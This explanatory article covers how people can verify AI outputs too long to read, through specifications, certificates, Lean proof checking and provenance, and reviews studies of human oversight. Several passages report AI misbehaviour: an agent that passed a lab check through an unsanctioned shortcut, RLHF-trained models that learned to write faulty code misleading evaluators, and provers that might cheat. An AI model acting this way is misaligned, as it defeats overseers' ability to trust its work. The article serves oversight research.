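# Checking AI outputs that people cannot read: trusted paths, provenance records and layers of verification tools

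## Why people cannot inspect these outputs, and what a trusted path is

Verifying an AI output means checking whether a proof, program, data analysis or plan that an AI system produced can be relied on. Until recently, a competent person could usually do this by reading the work. The most capable models now produce work that nobody can read through, so people need other grounds for accepting or rejecting it, such as evidence that a small program can check or a record of where the data came from. Most of the methods are older than the models, and mathematicians, software engineers, statistical offices and computer security specialists have long had to vouch for things that no single person could inspect in full.

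The machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 is 17 million lines long. A careful reviewer of program code reads perhaps 200 lines an hour. At that pace, reading the proof would take 85,000 hours, or about 42 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Forty-two reviewers working in parallel could finish in roughly a year, but none of them would have read the whole proof, and someone would still have to confirm that each part establishes what the reviewers of the other parts assumed.

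### A census table and the terms it illustrates

Readers of census tables have long been in the same situation. A health planner looks up how many people over 85 live in a district and sizes a clinic accordingly. Neither the planner nor any other reader has seen the forms used to compile the table, which many countries keep closed for decades. Suppose the statistics office gives this work to an AI system, which reads the forms, removes duplicates, fills in missing ages and produces the table.

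The table is the *output*. The *claim* is the statement about it that the planner needs to be true, in this case that 4,212 people over 85 lived in the district on census day. A machine cannot test "lived in" without a more exact definition, because some people have two homes and others were in hospital that night. The office therefore writes a *specification*, which states the claim precisely enough for a machine to check an output against it. The specification includes rules for which address counts and when two forms are duplicates.

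Along with the table, the system can deliver a *certificate*, extra evidence that lets a simple program confirm the claim. Here the certificate might list every form's serial number with the district and age the system assigned to it. The *checker*, the program that accepts or rejects the claim, only has to confirm that the serial numbers match the office's register of forms, that none occurs twice, and that the lines for people over 85 in the district add up to 4,212. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may sometimes reject a true claim, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. In mathematics, the checker is usually part of a proof assistant, a program in which people or machines write proofs in a formal language. The proof assistant's *kernel* is the small core that alone decides whether a proof is valid.

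The recount cannot show whether the system misread a handwritten 35 as an 85. Reading the forms correctly is therefore part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work for the final verdict to be right: the checker, the computer that runs it, the scanner, and the households that filled in the forms. A candid office publishes a *trust manifest*, which lists what people must still trust to accept the verdict. It also keeps *provenance*, a record of where the data came from and what happened to them at each step, so that a clerk can trace a doubtful figure back to particular forms.

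A recount cannot show whether the rule for filling in missing ages was sensible. For that, the office might use an *AI judge*, a model that criticises or grades another model's output. Adding layers of checking helps less than expected if the layers share a weakness. For example, if the tabulating program and the checker both load the same outdated map of district boundaries, both make errors, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. The office can measure how much a layer catches by planting *seeded defects*, such as fifty duplicated forms, and counting how many the layer finds.

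### Where "trusted path" comes from

The US Department of Defense used the term "trusted path" in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, revised in 1985 and known as the Orange Book. It meant a direct channel between a person at a terminal and the trusted part of the computer system. Without such a channel, a hostile program could imitate the login screen and collect the passwords people typed into it. For systems in the higher security classes, the criteria therefore required a channel that only the person or the trusted part could open, and that other software could not imitate. The best-known later example is pressing Ctrl-Alt-Delete before logging in to Windows. The operating system reserves this key combination for itself, so ordinary programs cannot intercept it.

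For AI outputs, the term needs to cover the whole route from the raw output to what the person reads, with every step either checked or deliberately trusted. The worry is still that something untrusted stands between the person and the facts, but this route has many more steps than a wire to a terminal. The census forms become records, then a table, then a chart, and then a sentence in a briefing. If a model writes "over 80" in the briefing instead of "over 85", even a sound checker for the table doesn't help a planner who reads only the briefing. Trusting the scanner is acceptable if someone decided to trust it and put it in the manifest, but a step that nobody noticed breaks the path even if it happens to work.

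### Why checking can be easier than finding

These methods are worthwhile because checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. In a solved Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box of the 81-cell grid contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. To check a finished grid, a program looks at 27 groups of nine cells, which takes 243 look-ups, and then compares the grid with the printed clues. The result is the same no matter who filled in the grid. Finding the solution by blind trial, with 30 clues and 51 empty cells, would mean searching 9⁵¹ candidates, about 5 × 10⁴⁸. Real solvers discard nearly all of these early, but as the grid gets larger, the work required by every known general solving method grows faster than the work of checking, which takes only about 3N² look-ups for an N by N grid.

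Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly in this way NP. Whether all of these problems can also be solved quickly, the P versus NP question, remains open. However, in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which held that the standard NP problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Finding answers faster does not make the checks any less valid.

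It can be easier to check a proof that something exists than to check that it doesn't. A filled grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows an equally short way to prove, for puzzles in general, that a puzzle has none. Security questions tend to be of the second kind. Once somebody points to a back door in a program, a second person can confirm it in minutes. Checking that a program has no back door means accounting for every line and every possible input, which is easy only if the program comes with evidence designed for that check.

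### Checking the output and checking the process

Checking a Sudoku requires only the finished grid. In ordinary life, people rely at least as much on what they know about the maker. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls verification *output-focused* when confidence rests on the thing itself, as when engineers measure the electricity from a new solar cell and find that it works. He calls it *process-focused* when confidence rests on whatever produced the thing, as when the cell comes from a company whose earlier cells all worked. An auditor's verdict can count as output-focused on this account, provided that the auditor's reliability does not depend on the maker's. An audit firm that the solar company funds and staffs fails that condition. Carlsmith suggests factoring as a purely output-focused check, because anyone can multiply two proposed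 factors and see whether they give the original number, however cunning the proposer is.

Most checking relies on both the output itself and assumptions about the process that produced it, and the reliance on process is easy to overlook. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail counts as evidence only because ordinary suspects are bad at inventing so much of it. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily, so the same story would be very weak evidence. Similarly, an employer's code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose. So a test that works well for human work can become less reliable when a more capable system does the work.

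A sound process matters even when nobody is deceiving anyone. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a computational biology laboratory where an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools) had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average the values for each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the agent passed, but a less typical fly would have led to a wrong answer. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

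However, the process, like the output, is too long for people to check by reading. Passi and Singh mention a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Asking the agents to explain their work would produce something shorter, but that explanation would also need to be verified.

### How people fare when they inspect AI output unaided

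Researchers described the difficulty before there was much AI output to inspect. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed "scalable oversight" as the problem of training a system towards a goal that takes too many resources for people to evaluate often. At about the same time, Paul Christiano wrote about "informed oversight", the problem that an overseer needs to know what the agent knows about an action to judge it properly. Plagiarism is a simple example, since a reader cannot tell from a story's text that its author copied it from an obscure book. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on aligning AI systems at OpenAI, gave a larger example in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagined a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A person asked whether the code contained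 a back door would not know. Aschenbrenner granted that judging work is easier than producing it, since a paper that takes months to write takes a couple of hours to assess, but he expected this advantage to run out as AI systems became more capable relative to people.

Experiments have since measured how well people check AI outputs, mostly outputs far smaller than that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, a deliberately planted fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing these tests did not guarantee a correct program. Participants still left 43 of 71 silent defects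 in place, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each task asked for a single function, so the length of the code is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

Skill and time both helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven members. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure sharpened attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure rests on very few cases, and the tasks varied a good deal in difficulty. The result still suggests that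 people will do poorly at supervising a system that is nearly always right.

Training can widen the gap between what is correct and what looks correct. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or a program imitating people's ratings, score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, though barely more were correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18 percentage points.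 The trained model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests and were harder to read.

The evaluators worked in a hurry and the models were small even for 2024, so those percentages should not be applied to current systems. The mechanism is more general, because a process that rewards approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts that mistakes in AI-written research will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also predicts that some mistakes will look unlike human ones. For example, an AI researcher might name a test file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few people would do that, so few reviewers would think to look for it. These predictions rest on an argument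 about where training leads, not yet on measurements.

In everyday software work, people often do not review AI outputs at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared body of code, that AI agents had submitted on the hosting site GitHub. Some 61% received no review. Of the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the remainder. A person therefore commented on about 16% of all the requests, and some of those comments were only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") or commands to an AI agent. AI authorship does not appear to explain the missing reviews, since in projects with both human and agent contributors, 29% of the agents' requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human ones. The reviewers did differ, with people alone handling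 25% of the reviewed human requests but only 8% of the reviewed agent requests.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to give it more effort. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed files in which some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool, although people had written all of the original code. The reviewers' eyes rested on labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved across these passages in equally long jumps, however, which the researchers take to mean that the reading was no more thorough. The experiment did not measure whether the extra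 time helped reviewers find more faults. Reviewers had at most ten minutes for each file, while a file of average length, 77 lines, would take about 23 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour.

Medicine has the longer record of studies on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each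 group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since every physician had access to AI advice, the trial shows how accuracy differed between good and bad advice, but does not show how the same physicians would have done alone.

Expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A commercial product should make far fewer wrong suggestions than this, so the study shows how people respond to bad advice but not how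 often they would receive it.

The most worrying finding for long outputs is that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that written or visual explanations do not reliably fix this and can raise trust in a wrong recommendation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly found that people grading language models' answers skimmed, matched keywords and gave mostly positive scores even to contradictory answers. Fluent, well-organised prose encouraged them to fill in the gaps themselves.

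People inspect outputs better when they have more time, more skill or a recent scare, but none of these is enough to cover 85,000 hours. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers inspect selected evidence about what agents produce instead of trying to read all of it. The selection is the weak point, because if the agent picks the evidence and writes it up persuasively, the reviewer is in the same position as the hurried evaluators. A trusted path needs evidence whose strength does not depend on the honesty or skill of whoever supplied it.

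Building a trusted path starts with stating the claim, both in words a person can read and in a specification a machine can check. The AI system then supplies evidence that a small program can verify, and somebody has to verify that program. The 17-million-line proof is a full-scale example of these steps working together. An output that rests on data rather than axioms, such as a census table compiled from forms people filled in, also needs a record of where every part of it came from. Most readers will see only a summary or a single figure, which needs its own link to the source. Where nobody can write a specification, AI critics and judges have to check the output as well as they can. The last step is to combine the layers, measure how well they catch deliberately planted defects, and decide whether to accept the output.

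## Stating the claim in a form a person can read and a machine can check

When a checker accepts an output, it confirms only that the output meets the specification. It cannot detect whether the specification differs from what the person wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, because the user's intent exists only in the user's head. People can therefore leave a proof millions of lines long to a machine, but somebody they trust still has to read the specification.

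In mathematics, the specification is the formal statement of the theorem, together with the definitions it uses. The reference manual for Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians, warns that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning. For high-risk cases, such as proofs from an AI system that might cheat, the manual recommends first writing the statement in a trusted environment, in a "challenge" file that contains no proofs. The system must then prove that statement and cannot substitute an easier one.

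### A sorting program and Fermat's Last Theorem

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the result be larger than the next. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, uses this example to show how easily a specification goes wrong. Given the list 1, 6, 7, 2, a program could return 1, 42, 100 and still meet the specification. A program that always returned an empty list would also meet it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A verifier would therefore accept a proof that this useless program meets its specification for every possible input.

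The missing condition is that the result contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. With both conditions, the only acceptable answer for 1, 6, 7, 2 is 1, 2, 6, 7. Without the counts, a program could turn 2, 2, 5 into 2, 5. A specification can also require too much. If it required the result to equal the input, only lists that were already in order could satisfy it, so no proof that a sorting program met it could succeed.

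A specification that is too strong usually causes trouble early, because the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason, but one that is too weak lets the proof succeed. In January 2022, Notional Finance discovered that a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) allowed double spending. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and people who inspected it by hand had missed this. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification errors across six real systems that developers had formally verified.

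Mathematical statements can go wrong in equally small ways. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero fixes the statement.

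Lean accepts Buzzard's faulty version as a statement, because a false statement breaks no rule of the language. But it would reject every attempted proof, so someone would probably notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example using the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval with its endpoints, attains its maximum. This means there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If a translator swaps the order of the two conditions, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

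Lean's conventions can also hide a mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines a number as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles, and Lean then accepts theorems about the number even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

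### When the statement itself is long

Buzzard's first question about any Lean proof is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a competent reader can check this within a minute. Other theorems use concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-checked mathematics, does not yet contain, so someone has to read the definitions of those concepts too. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

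The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. Reading these at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours, which is feasible, though a careful reader would need longer and would have to know the groups well. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

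He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable, because a slip in a definition could easily leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally described every finite group, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless.

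Reading the formal statements of an ordinary research paper can be much less demanding. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his own papers had correct formal versions, despite his limited programming experience. But someone reading an AI system's new results would not already know exactly what each theorem should state, as he did.

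The mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 shows why readers cannot skip this step. Buzzard counted 722 papers, all from an internal model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. It warned in the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without Lean versions "could have issues", and it has since retracted three such papers because of a sign error.

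Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of them, or 13%, Buzzard found that the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, without any restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining theorems would fail a proper comparison. But a reader cannot tell from a "Lean" label next to a title which theorem Lean has checked.

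### A true theorem and an unchecked argument

In September 2026, OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A written paper, accompanied by a Lean proof, argues that a solution can "blow up", meaning the flow's speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

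Their argument starts from how AI systems usually translate written proofs into Lean. The system receives the theorem in Lean and the written proof, then revises its own Lean proof until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the Lean proof follows the written reasoning. If the written proof contains a false step, the system can succeed only by departing from that proof.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they supplied a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could wrongly conclude that the original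 proof was sound.

They found similar departures in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different method to bound the effect of pressure, and gets a different bound.

Neither difference is an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found one. The m + 4 argument looks sound as written. It breaks the functions into waves and works if the sum of the waves' sizes is finite. One step of the calculation enlarges each wave roughly in proportion to its frequency, while the four extra derivatives shrink it by the fourth power of the frequency. The sizes therefore fall with the cube of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean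 proof reuses a general lemma in which the sizes fall with the fourth power, and this requires one more derivative.

The dispute largely goes away once readers ask separately whether the formal theorem is true and whether the written argument is right. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, apart from the small risk of a fault in Lean's kernel, and Bastounis and colleagues accept this. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The written argument could still be wrong, which hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that blow-up can occur. But a mathematician who wants to cite the m + 4 lemma in new work cannot rely on the Lean check, because it covers a different lemma.

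Checking the written argument requires a translator that follows the text. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes splitting a written proof into structural segments instead of searching for any proof of the whole theorem. *FaithformBench* (2026) adds that a faithful translator must carry over invalid steps. For the false factorisation above, the translator would have to write that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and Lean would then reject the proof at that step.

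Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. Some texts define objects whose existence is harder to decide than whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No translator can therefore refuse exactly the texts that have no faithful translation, but people can still check a particular translation, just as programmers can prove that a particular program stops even though no method works for all programs.

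### What a specification leaves open

A formal statement can match the official problem exactly and still miss what people wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling the Navier–Stokes problem. Its official statement, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, includes an option with an external force acting on the fluid, but most specialists had in mind a fluid without one. OpenAI's model used this option and constructed a very contrived force that makes the flow blow up. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the mathematician Luis Silvestre regards the Clay problem as settled but the main problem as open. Three mathematicians later posted a proof that the method cannot work without a force of this kind.

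A specification permits whatever it does not forbid. People who work together rarely notice this because they share many unwritten assumptions. A human programmer told to "sort this list" assumes that the result should contain the same items. An AI system that tries many approaches until a checker accepts one is more likely to produce something permitted but unwanted. Even the repaired sorting specification does not limit running time or forbid the program from sending the list to a stranger. Before relying on a specification, it therefore helps to ask what else an output could do while still meeting it.

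### How to test a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention, but people can test specifications much as they test programs. The easiest test uses cases with known answers, and people can run it before anyone has written the program. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject 3, 2, 1, the shorter list 1, 2 and the empty list. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had rated as strong. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists and no item to occur twice. An automated test with altered outputs showed that an empty list would always pass. The repaired specification requires an item to appear in the result exactly when it occurs in both lists.

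Sometimes users have not decided what the right answer is. Lahiri's TiCoder system writes several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2 or just 2. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without this help and 84% with it.

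The next test is to derive easy consequences. If a sorting specification is right, it should follow that the result is as long as the input and that sorting a second time changes nothing. A specification that requires only order fails the length test. For the classification of finite simple groups, someone could ask for a proof that the formal definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, describes a group of the known size, 7,920 elements. Goldweber and colleagues call such small proofs spec-testing proofs. They caution that a proof may also fail because the verifier needs more hints, so someone has to investigate before blaming the specification.

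One way to test whether a specification is too weak is to alter the program or the specification and run the verifier again. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code and a verifier checks the code against them. The tool plants faults in a program that has passed. If the faulty version also passes, the specification may be missing a condition. Goldweber and colleagues instead strengthen the specification. If the program still passes, it does something the original specification did not require, and a person decides whether the specification should have required it.

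However, random errors in code do not closely resemble misunderstandings of the task. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) therefore has a language model change the task slightly and write a program for the changed task. For example, the program might keep duplicates that the user wanted to drop. Conventional alterations did not cover 55% of the resulting variants.

Translating the specification back into plain language helps people who cannot read the formal version. This works best if the translator has not seen the original wording, since otherwise a person or model may recognise a garbled Fermat's Last Theorem and write out the correct one. The comparison should run in both directions. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) tell a model to find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each clause of the English, then to look for anything in the Lean that is not in the English. People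 tend to skip this second step, but it can reveal an added assumption that weakens the theorem.

The back-translation can itself be wrong, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, and AI systems have a mixed record at making the comparison. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Comparing statements phrase by phrase may help researchers improve such checks. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides 460 pairs of informal and formal statements with 4,982 links between matching phrases, which researchers can use to test whether a model finds the right correspondences.

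The most demanding test compares independently written versions of a specification. If a solver can prove that two versions are equivalent, any mistake in one must also be in the other. Versions from the same model are less independent than they look. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify the small task of returning the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Eight attempts shared the same mistake, which allowed −1 as an answer for every list. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the incorrect specification.

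Their remedy is to make the model write the specification in two artificial languages that break the problem up differently, and to accept it only if the two versions prove equivalent. Accepted specifications that admitted the correct outputs ruled out 98.6% of faulty programs on one benchmark and 96.2% on a harder one, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative. Both versions still start from the same description of the task, so two faithful translations can agree on something the user did not mean. If the versions disagree, the description may be ambiguous, and the user can then clarify it.

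### When nobody can specify what they want

Much of what people want from AI systems, such as a wise policy or a helpful report, cannot be specified in a form that a program can test. Lahiri accepts that full specifications are often unattainable and recommends partial ones, starting with a few tests where misunderstandings are likely. When language models wrote partial specifications, in the form of conditions that a function's result should meet, these caught one in eight of the known bugs in a large collection of Java projects.

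The same approach works outside software. A hospital cannot define a good staff roster, but it can specify that every shift includes a qualified nurse, that nobody works more hours than their contract allows and that everyone has 11 hours of rest between shifts. A short program can confirm these conditions for a thousand employees, and managers can spend their time on what it cannot check. A roster that meets all three conditions might still give one nurse every weekend shift, so the hospital should label it with the conditions the program confirmed, not just as "verified".

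## Getting evidence that a small program can check

A short program can check the hospital's roster directly, because the roster contains everything the conditions refer to. It is harder to test from the output alone an AI system's claim that no roster satisfies the conditions, or that a program it wrote never crashes. Repeating the work would take as long as doing it the first time, and the program that repeated it would be just as hard to trust. A certificate breaks the claim into steps so simple that a small checker can confirm each one.

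### A divisor and a contradiction

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Suppose a system answers that for 1,071 and 462 it is 21. Division confirms that 21 goes into 1,071 exactly 51 times and into 462 exactly 22 times, but the wrong answer 7 would pass the same test. The checker also needs a reason why nothing larger than 21 divides both numbers. Two coefficients, 7 and −3, provide it:

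7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 3,234 − 3,213 = 21

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A system that gave 7 as the greatest common divisor could not find coefficients to support its answer, because every combination of this kind is a multiple of 21. Finding the greatest common divisor is also quick, so using the coefficients as a certificate saves little time here, but it means the user doesn't have to trust the program that found the answer.

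A certifying algorithm returns, with every answer, evidence that a small program can check. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed the field in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Mehlhorn had learned the value of such evidence from LEDA, a software library he helped to write. LEDA could test whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a user sent in a correct drawing of a network that LEDA had wrongly reported as impossible to draw this way. Later versions return either a drawing or a part of the network that matches one of two patterns known to be impossible to draw without crossing lines.

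Certificates can also show that a set of conditions is contradictory. Programs called SAT solvers look for a way to make a list of conditions true, and security analysts use them to show that no attack on a system exists. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions called clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
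3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first adds a fifth clause, "x", with a hint to use clauses 1 and 2. The checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. The second step has a hint to use clauses 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so no choice of x and y satisfies all four clauses.

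Trying all four combinations would be just as quick here, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A certificate can still work if the solver finds a manageable chain of steps. The hints keep the checker simple, because without them it would have to search for the right clauses itself. The certificates in Philipp's tests were as large as 4.6 gigabytes, too long for anyone to read, but the checker only has to follow one short step at a time.

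### A check that uses chance

Some outputs need no certificate, because a checker can test them with random numbers. Multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, takes a trillion multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check the result with much less computation.

The system reports a matrix C as the product of the two matrices, A and B. The checker draws a random column r of 10,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is correct, the two results must match. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes 100 million multiplications, and each round does this three times.

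For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times (11, 15) is (41, 93). The reported product times r is (41, 94), so the checker rejects it. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the checker misses the error.

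A wrong product has at least one wrong entry, and one number in r multiplies that entry. If the rest of r is held fixed, at most one of that number's two possible values, 0 or 1, can make the errors in that row cancel out. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with a chance of at most one half, and 20 rounds miss it with a chance of at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, less than a hundredth of the trillion.

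This holds even for errors meant to deceive, as long as the system could not predict r. If it knew r beforehand, it could raise one entry in a row and lower another so that the errors cancelled. The checker should therefore draw its random numbers only after the system has delivered the product. Calculations with rounded decimals also need some tolerance, so the check can miss small errors.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this kind of test into a general method in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker checks one answer at a time and does not try to show that the program is always right. It can also run the program on other inputs, which helps it check claims that something does not exist.

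### Why "no better solution exists" is harder to certify

A checker can verify a system's claim to have found a delivery route of 812 kilometres by adding up the distances. But the route itself is poor evidence that no shorter one exists, because that claim is about all the other possible routes.

Some claims of this kind do have short certificates. One example is the greatest common divisor, where the coefficients rule out every larger divisor. For another, suppose a workshop has 10 hours for sawing and 8 for painting. A table needs two hours of sawing and one of painting, and a chair needs one of sawing and two of painting. The workshop can make four tables and two chairs. It cannot make more than six items, because each takes three hours in total and there are only 18. For linear problems like this one, if the quantities can be fractions, some weighted sum of the limits always proves that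 the best solution is optimal.

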